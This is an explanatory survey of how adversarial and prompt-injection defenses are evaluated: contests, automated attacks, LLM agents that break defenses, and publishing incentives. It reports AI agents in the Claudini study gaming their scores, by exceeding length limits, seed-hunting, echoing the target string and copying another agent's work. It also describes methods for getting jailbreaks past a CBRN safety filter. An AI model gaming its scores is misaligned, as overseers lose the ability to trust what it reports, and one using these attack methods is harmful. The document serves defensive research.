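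Gray Swan relaunched the Arena in October 2026 with a contest on prompt injections hidden in web pages or forum posts. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the $300,000 in prizes, and Gray Swan planned to add scenarios every week until November 2. The Arena's community has about 15,000 members, but the number of people willing and able to attack the best models has shrunk because setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical skill. The size of the community is therefore a poor measure of how many capable attackers a given model faces.

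### What an unclaimed prize shows

A winning entry proves that the defense has failed, but if nobody wins, the strength of the evidence for the defense depends on who tried and how hard. Suppose each serious entrant independently has a 5% chance of breaking a defense before the deadline. The breakable defense then has a 36% chance of surviving 20 entrants and a 0.6% chance of surviving 100.

Organizers rarely know how many entrants were serious, so they should at least report the number of attempts and the hours people spent. The prize also has to be worth the work. A skilled attacker may not spend a month on a small chance of winning $15,000, and a criminal who could earn more by using the attack has no reason to enter.

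Anthropic's two rounds illustrate the problem, although the comparison isn't exact because the company changed the system between them. Thousands of hours without a winner were good evidence that the first version was hard to break, but poor evidence about the version that people could actually use. A claim that a defense survived should therefore specify which version entrants attacked and what they could see. If the weights were secret, as in the CIFAR-10 contest, survival supports only a claim about attackers who don't have the weights.

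### Searching over known attack components

Contests take months to organize, and most defenses never get one. A program could attack all of them, but in 2020 Tramèr and colleagues concluded from their 13 breaks that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". A year later, Yao and colleagues automated part of the work. They observed that experts mostly combine the same techniques, and sorted these into three groups:

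- attack algorithms and their settings, such as PGD, Square Attack or the number of random draws
- changes to the network that make it easier to attack, such as removing a layer or replacing its gradient with one of three BPDA substitutes
- loss functions, which can be targeted or untargeted and can use either logits or probabilities

Their program first tries every possible change to the network with a default attack and keeps the best. It then tries 64 combinations of attack, settings and loss on 100 images, drops the worst three-quarters, and tests the rest on more images until one remains. It repeats this search twice on the images that are still unbroken to produce a sequence of three attacks. The program computes adversarial examples on the altered network but always checks them on the real defense.

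Yao and colleagues tested the program on 24 CIFAR-10 defenses. On ten of them, it found clearly stronger attacks than AutoAttack, lowering accuracy by a further 3.0 to 50.8 points. On the other 14, its attacks were about as strong as AutoAttack and typically ran twice as fast. The table shows accuracy under attack for four of the defenses.

| Defense | AutoAttack | Search | Search with more computation |
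|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Gowal et al.) | 62.80% | 62.79% | – |
| Input transformations (Guo et al.) | 22.30% | 12.14% | – |
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training, at 4/255 | 64.91% | 63.56% | 17.70% |
| Detector (Stutz et al.) | 77.64% | 39.54% | 26.87% |

The program gained almost nothing on adversarially trained networks, which fits other evidence that AutoAttack is close to the best known attack on them. It gained most on defenses with unusual parts. The third row shows that the result can depend heavily on the computing budget. The program seemed to confirm that the defense was robust under a normal time limit, but most of the apparent robustness disappeared when each attack had 30 seconds per image. With that longer limit, the search took about 26 hours and the final attack 38 hours on one GPU.

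Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their program can't invent new techniques. For example, it didn't have the mixing technique that Tramèr and colleagues had used to break the detector from "Turning a Weakness into a Strength". It still reduced accuracy to 3.07% with a weak form of PGD, which avoided the detector because it didn't make the model overconfident.

### GPT-4 as a programmer

When Carlini broke AI-Guardian in 2023, he had GPT-4 write all the attack code. He supplied the ideas and fixed simple bugs by hand when that was quicker. GPT-4 rarely made mistakes in routine code, such as a training loop, but did in more complicated algorithms. It kept repeating errors he had already corrected, and when an instruction was unclear, it produced an answer instead of a clarifying question.

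The published transcript includes several failed attacks, which Carlini blames on his own ideas. His first working method needed hundreds of thousands of queries, so he thought of one that needed fewer and had GPT-4 write that too. He was sure he could have written the code faster himself. He compares the experience with advising four undergraduates who had never attacked a defense before. The students had to read the literature first, while GPT-4's training already covered the common attacks, but unlike GPT-4 they learned from their mistakes.

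### AutoAdvExBench

Two years later, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested in *AutoAdvExBench* whether language models could break defenses without a person supplying the ideas. The model receives a defense's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must return altered versions of those images. An attack succeeds if it brings the defense's accuracy below half its accuracy on unaltered images.

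To find defenses, the researchers started with 612,495 research papers from the previous ten years. Automatic filters cut these to 1,652 that might describe a defense, and the researchers picked 211 that were different enough from each other and came with code. Most of the code still did not run after a few hours of work, which left 51 implementations from 46 papers. The researchers added 24 defenses from exercises in a Google self-study course, which use similar ideas but have short, clean code.

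General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defenses, so the researchers built an agent that works in four stages. The table shows how far it got on the 51 real defenses with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Stage | Defenses that reached it |
|---|---|
| Run the defense on an image and get an answer | 31 |
| Compute gradients through it | 22 |
| Attack it with FGSM | 13 |
| Attack it with PGD | 11 |

The agent never got 20 of the defenses to run properly. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version. These failures don't show whether the defenses are robust.

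Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported different success rates in their preprint and in the conference version, which added a newer model and a combination of several agents.

| Attacker | Version | Exercise-style defenses | Real defenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Both | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Preprint | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Conference | 79% | 30% |
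| Best combination of agents | Conference | 87% | 37% |

The preprint gives both 6 and 9 successes out of 51 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on real defenses, so the exact figure is uncertain. With either figure, the gap between real defenses and exercises is large. A developer who tested only on exercises would have seen little difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4, although Opus 4 broke about twice as many real defenses.

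A perfect score may also be impossible. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model has 87.3% accuracy on unaltered images, and the strongest known attacks reduce that to about 44%, just over half the original figure. Every attacker would be scored as failing against a robust defense like this. On the other hand, researchers had already published attacks on some of the defenses, though giving the model those papers didn't help it much. The scores come from models released in 2024 and 2025, so they are best read as a lower limit on what current models can do.

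### Claudini: agents that improve the attack

*Claudini* (2026) gives an agent a narrower job. The agent doesn't write jailbreaks. It writes the optimization program that searches for them, starting from 33 published methods related to GCG. The main experiments used Claude Opus 4.6, which repeated this cycle about 100 times:

1. Read the existing methods and their scores.
2. Propose a new method and write the code.
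3. Run it on a GPU with a fixed computing budget.
4. Look at the result and decide what to try next.

The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that labels messages as safe or unsafe. The agent developed its methods on a single harmful request, and the researchers then tested them on 40 new requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best published method got 47.5% of these past the filter, while the agent's best methods from two separate runs got 75% and 80% through. The researchers picked the method with the highest test score from each run, which slightly inflates the agent's results, but that alone can't explain a lead of 13 requests out of 40.

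The second experiment is more convincing because the agent never saw the target model. It developed methods for making three small models output random strings of tokens. The researchers then used the best of these methods for a prompt injection attack on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist such attacks. The method made the model print "Hacked" in all 50 test cases. The best published method succeeded in 82%, even after an automatic tuning program had tried 100 settings for each of 25 methods.

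Most of the gains came from combining parts of published methods and adjusting their settings. The few new ideas were mainly ways to get the search unstuck, such as changing some tokens at random after a long time without progress. Having the library of old methods helped Claude a great deal. With all 33 methods, it reached a loss of 0.12 on one of the small models. Starting from GCG alone, it reached 2.12, even though it could search the internet.

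The agents also tried to get good scores without improving the attack. Late in one run, Claude lengthened the attack text beyond the limit and searched for lucky random seeds, which lowered the training loss but didn't help on new requests. GPT-5.5 noticed within eight attempts that it could put the target string in the input and have the model repeat it. In another run, GPT-5.5 looked at the solutions of a Claude agent on the same machines and tried to build on them, so the researchers stopped the run and restarted it from an earlier point.

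Attackers can also do this with an open-weight model. The Chinese model Kimi K2.6 did about as well as Claude, and its best method also succeeded every time on the 70-billion-parameter target.

### Should every defense have to survive an agent?

*Claudini* argues that agent-run attacks should be the minimum test for any new defense. The case is strongest for defenses of open language models, where the attack code is public and an agent can run for days without supervision. Designers could no longer say they lacked the expertise to build a strong attack.

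Automated adaptive attacks can also reveal differences between defenses that a fixed attack misses. *AutoDojo* (2026) ran such attacks on ten prompt-injection defenses. On a GPT-4o-mini agent, a fixed attack had almost never succeeded against five of them. The adaptive attack succeeded more often against four of these five, but not against Progent, which restricts the actions an agent may take. *AutoRISE* (2026) found that attackers did better with more freedom. An agent that could rewrite its whole attack program beat one that could only choose from a library of strategies, which beat one that could only adjust settings.

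However, *Claudini* tested its agents on a task where the right score was already known. Many defenses fail in ways that make the score misleading. In asymmetrical adversarial training, for example, the designers' loss could rise without changing the model's answer, so an agent told to raise it would have wasted its effort. An agent may also fail because it can't get old code to run, as in AutoAdvExBench, and a designer could mistake that failure for robustness.

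Designers could also overfit to the agent, just as they can to AutoAttack. Requiring the test would still be worthwhile, because any valid attack the agent finds settles the matter. For a failed attack to count in the defense's favor, the designers should do at least the following:

- Give the agent the complete defense, code that already runs, and the published attacks on similar defenses.
- Plant errors in a copy of the defense, as Zimmermann and colleagues suggest, and confirm that the agent's attack finds them.
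- Start a fresh run after the last change to the defense, and report the model, the number of attempts and the computing budget.
- Have a person read the agent's best attempts and check whether it was attacking the defense or gaming the score.

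## How often published defenses fail, and why flawed tests get published

Nobody knows what share of published adversarial defenses would fail a strong test. Researchers have re-tested small groups of defenses, and most of the defenses did worse than their designers had claimed.

| Year | Study | How the researchers chose the defenses | Tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Carlini and Wagner | Detectors from seven papers | 10 | 9 broken, 1 partly |
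| 2018 | Athalye and colleagues | Every uncertified white-box defense at one conference | 9 | 6 broken, 1 partly |
| 2020 | Tramèr and colleagues | Clear examples of different ideas from three conferences | 13 | 13 circumvented |
| 2020 | Croce and Hein | Deterministic models from published papers | 49 | 48 below the claimed accuracy, 13 of them by over 10 points |
| 2022 | Croce and colleagues | Defenses that adapt to each input | 9 | 9 below the claimed accuracy |
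| 2022 | Mujkanovic and colleagues | Usually the most cited graph defense of each type | 7 | Almost half worse than no defense |
| 2025 | *The Attacker Moves Second* | Four kinds of language-model defense | 12 | 12 bypassed, most with over 90% attack success |

These results can't be combined into one failure rate, because "broken" has no fixed meaning. In the 2022 study of defenses that adapt to each input, all nine defenses were less accurate than their papers reported. Five lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy, and two ended below 10%. The failure rate is therefore 100%, 56% or 22%, depending on the definition.

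Writers who repeat these totals also tend to overstate them. Talluri writes that Croce and Hein found overestimates of more than 10 points "in most cases", but they found them for 13 of 49 deterministic models. In the abstract of *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) write that attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against all twelve language-model defenses, but the attacks reached that rate against most of them, not all. In AutoAdvExBench, Carlini and colleagues credit the 2018 study with breaking eight defenses, but it counted seven, including the partial break.

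### Why nobody can calculate a failure rate

The 2018 study comes closest to a fair count because it covered every defense of its kind at one conference. Seven of the nine defenses failed, or 78%. If the three defenses that the study left out all held up, the rate for all twelve would be 58%. Nine is also a small sample, so even if it were drawn at random from all such defenses, the true rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 97%.

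Attackers usually pick defenses that look interesting, famous or weak. They are more likely to attack a defense if its paper reports impossible figures, as the Sabre paper did. Carlini and colleagues also point out that researchers don't usually regard breaking a single defense as a contribution, so attack papers tend to cover several at once. A team that tries to break a defense and fails has even less to publish.

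The failure rate also depends on whether researchers count papers or distinct ideas. Adversarial training has mostly held up, and it has dozens of variants, most of which differ in ways that make no difference to an attacker. Counting every paper would therefore give a lower failure rate.

AutoAdvExBench has the most complete list of defenses, with 1,652 papers that might describe one. It cites over thirty peer-reviewed defenses that later work showed to be ineffective. That is about 2% of the list, but outside researchers have probably never tried to break the defenses in most of the other papers.

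To estimate the failure rate, researchers would have to pick papers at random from such a list, define failure in advance, put similar effort into each defense and report the ones they couldn't break. They would need to test about 100 defenses to get within 10 percentage points of the true rate. Four people took two months to break 13 defenses in 2020, so at that pace 100 would take about 15 months. Researchers would also have to rebuild defenses whose code is missing or no longer runs, because leaving those out could bias the result.

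None of the studies in the table did this, and neither did AutoAdvExBench, which includes only distinct defenses with working code. Its developers also warn that a successful attack in the benchmark doesn't prove that a defense is broken, because they may have simplified the defense or chosen poor settings for it.

### How designers test their own defenses

In 2019, Carlini and colleagues estimated that one paper re-evaluated earlier defenses for every ten that proposed new ones. A single re-evaluation can cover ten defenses, so this ratio doesn't show how many defenses were not re-evaluated.

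Later counts cover how designers tested their own defenses. Ten of the 13 papers in the 2020 study included an adaptive attack, but almost none of the 49 graph defenses surveyed in 2022 had faced one. *SoK* (2025) reviews defenses against backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that an attacker plants in a model during training. Designers considered an adaptive attacker for about 58% of these defenses, and did so more often in papers at security conferences (67%) than at AI conferences (55%). These figures don't measure how strong the attacks were. All ten adaptive attacks in the 2020 study had missed errors that a better attack found.

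The evidence for AI agents is limited to general judgments. *Agentic AI Security* (2025) and *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) both report that most evaluations use fixed attacks. The second survey adds that most evaluations leave out the false-positive rate. Google's Gemini team makes a similar complaint about academic work in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025).

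Narisetty and colleagues re-tested Progent, an agent defense that checks each attempted action against a set of rules, and it held up. On a small open model, Progent cut the success rate of standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and a handwritten adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. But an adaptive attack that does worse than a standard one may simply be weak. Narisetty and colleagues tried only one attack template and say that a stronger attack remains to be tested.

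### The same mistakes in privacy research

Some defenses are meant to stop a model from revealing its training data. Researchers test them with membership inference attacks, in which an attacker guesses whether a particular record was in the training set. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, re-tested five defenses on CIFAR-10 and found that earlier tests had underestimated the leakage by about a factor of ten. They left out several well-known defenses that others had already broken, so their sample was skewed toward defenses that had not yet been broken.

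The first mistake was averaging over all records. Aerni and colleagues attacked an ordinary model and allowed the attack to mistake 0.1% of the images outside the training set for training images. The attack identified 4% of the training images overall, but it identified the most exposed image 99.9% of the time. They also describe an absurd "defense" that reveals only whether one particular person is in the data. With 50,000 records, the leak would barely change the average. Their test adds 500 records chosen to be easy to expose, such as mislabeled pictures, and measures leakage only for those.

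The second mistake was using weak attacks, or attacks that ignored how the defense worked. For example, one defense replaces the model's confidence scores with random ones ranked in the same order, which hides the information that standard attacks use.

The third was comparing the defenses with poor alternatives. Differentially private training limits each record's influence and adds noise, and enough noise makes it possible to prove privacy. None of the original tests compared the defense with a version of this method that had more than 80% accuracy. Aerni and colleagues reduced the noise until accuracy matched that of the five defenses, at 88% or more. The proof then became meaningless, but the method still leaked less than any of the five. Sabre's designers made a similar mistake when they understated the robustness of adversarial training.

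### Carlini's three explanations

In 2020, Carlini gave three reasons why conferences kept accepting broken defenses: testing is hard, there are too few expert reviewers, and designers gain nothing by breaking their own work.

The ten failed adaptive attacks in the 2020 study are good evidence that testing is hard. According to Carlini, the designers knew about gradient masking and argued at length that it didn't explain their results, but it did. Even experienced attackers make mistakes, as Zhang and colleagues did in the first version of their attack on the 2024 ensemble defense. However, they partly broke that defense using only existing techniques, and they say the problem with current evaluations is mainly their method.

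IEEE S&P accepted AI-Guardian in 2023 and Sabre in 2024, even though both papers contained impossible figures that a reviewer could have spotted without running any code. The difficulty of evaluating defenses therefore doesn't explain why these papers were accepted.

These cases fit the second explanation better. Carlini reported that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS each received between 50 and 100 submissions about defenses. If a conference receives 75, and each has a 5% chance of getting no reviewer who knows how to test a defense, the chance that at least one gets no such reviewer is 98%. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) report in *Position* that NeurIPS received over 27,000 submissions in 2025, a tenfold increase in less than a decade. Reviewers have only a few weeks, and Schaeffer and colleagues say that finding and proving a deep flaw usually takes much longer.

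But the expertise needed to break such defenses is no longer as scarce as it was. Carlini wrote in 2024 that hundreds of people, if not thousands, could do it, and he wondered why dozens weren't racing to. He offered to buy dinner for anyone who broke the next one published at a top security conference before he did. He also compared these papers to a claimed proof that P = NP, a famous open problem. Even a non-expert reviewer would call in a specialist to check such a proof. On this view, reviewers don't all need to be able to test a defense, but they need to know how often such claims fail.

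The third explanation is motive, which is harder to check. Carlini doesn't think designers test badly on purpose. They have limited time, nobody requires a strong attack, and finding one would leave them with nothing to publish. Outsiders also get little reward for exposing weak tests. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a researcher who found that a new training method had beaten only a badly tuned rival. He said so on social media but never wrote a paper, because he thought the field wouldn't value it.

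Publishing a correction is also difficult. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the largest machine-learning conferences generally can't force authors to withdraw a flawed paper or attach a correction to it. Security conferences may not do much better. Carlini emailed Sabre's designers six times in six weeks for their latest fix, then asked the conference's chairs for help. He got nothing he could test until after he had published his criticism.

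All of these explanations probably contribute, but nobody has measured how much each one does. Incentives seem to matter most in explaining why errors last, since many people now have the skills to find them.

### Does the field overvalue attacks?

*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) argues that the field rewards attacks too much. Zhang sorted the papers cited in 16 systematic reviews into 644 on attacks and 518 on defenses, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. In a second set of surveys, the ratio averaged 2.15 to 1.

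Both ratios depend heavily on the method. Before Zhang removed duplicates, the 16 reviews cited 787 attack papers and 563 defense papers, a ratio of 1.40. Leaving out one review of black-box attacks, which cites 172 attack papers and 5 defense papers, lowers the ratio to 1.10. Leaving out a review of certified defenses instead raises it to 1.92. The 2.15 figure is an average of 15 ratios, which tends to come out high. For example, if one survey had twice as many attacks as defenses and another had the reverse, their ratios would average 1.25, even if the totals were equal. Adding up the papers in those 15 surveys gives a ratio of 1.68.

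The balance of attack and defense papers also varies by venue. In the first set, security venues published 2.10 attack papers per defense paper, while NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR each published more defense papers than attack papers.

Zhang's ratios are consistent with the 2019 estimate, because researchers can publish many new attacks while rarely checking whether defenses work. Most papers that Zhang counts as attacks could target undefended models, while the 2019 estimate covers only papers that re-test defenses.

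Zhang also objects that an attack needs to succeed only once, under favorable conditions, while people expect a defense to work across many models and against attackers who adapt. This difference is unavoidable when a paper claims robustness, because one valid counterexample refutes the claim. The objection is fairer when an attack paper claims that a threat is serious in practice. For example, some attacks that reconstruct training data work best when a model trains on one example at a time.

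Zhang doesn't want fewer attack papers and doesn't propose a specific remedy. Zhang also concedes that some fields may still need to map their threats first, and that companies may use defenses they never publish. Rewarding defense research more could help, but without better tests it would probably also produce more defenses that don't work.

### Comparing the remedies

A short review checklist is the easiest remedy. The basic checks in the 2019 guide would have exposed the impossible figures in both S&P papers, but a checklist is much less useful when a weak attack produces a plausible figure.

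Requiring code helps with those harder cases, because outsiders can then run their own attacks, as Carlini did with Sabre. But AutoAdvExBench found that much of the released code doesn't run, so conferences should also ask for the trained model, installation instructions and a simple command that runs the defense. The 2025 study of language models also recommends making defenses easy for people to query, since human attackers often do better than programs.

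Carlini would also like conferences to accept narrower claims. He says that good papers with restricted threat models get rejected, while papers that claim a defense works against everything get accepted. Narrower claims are easier to test and more likely to be true. This change depends on reviewers rewarding different things, and it wouldn't prevent bugs in the tests.

Giving researchers credit for negative results addresses these incentives. NeurIPS (2026) now lets authors submit a paper as "Negative Results", but it tells reviewers that the result must be surprising, matter to the field and rest on deeper analysis than a report of a failed experiment. Designers who break their own defense would rarely meet that standard, because such failures are too common to be surprising.

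Schaeffer and colleagues propose a separate conference track for refutations and critiques, where the criticized authors would take part in the review. The track would reward outsiders for re-testing a single defense, even with known techniques. NeurIPS published the proposal in 2025 but hasn't adopted it in that form. In May 2026, it announced that it would try including the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, a long-running venue for papers that re-test published claims, as an official track. To qualify, a paper must first pass review at the journal TMLR.
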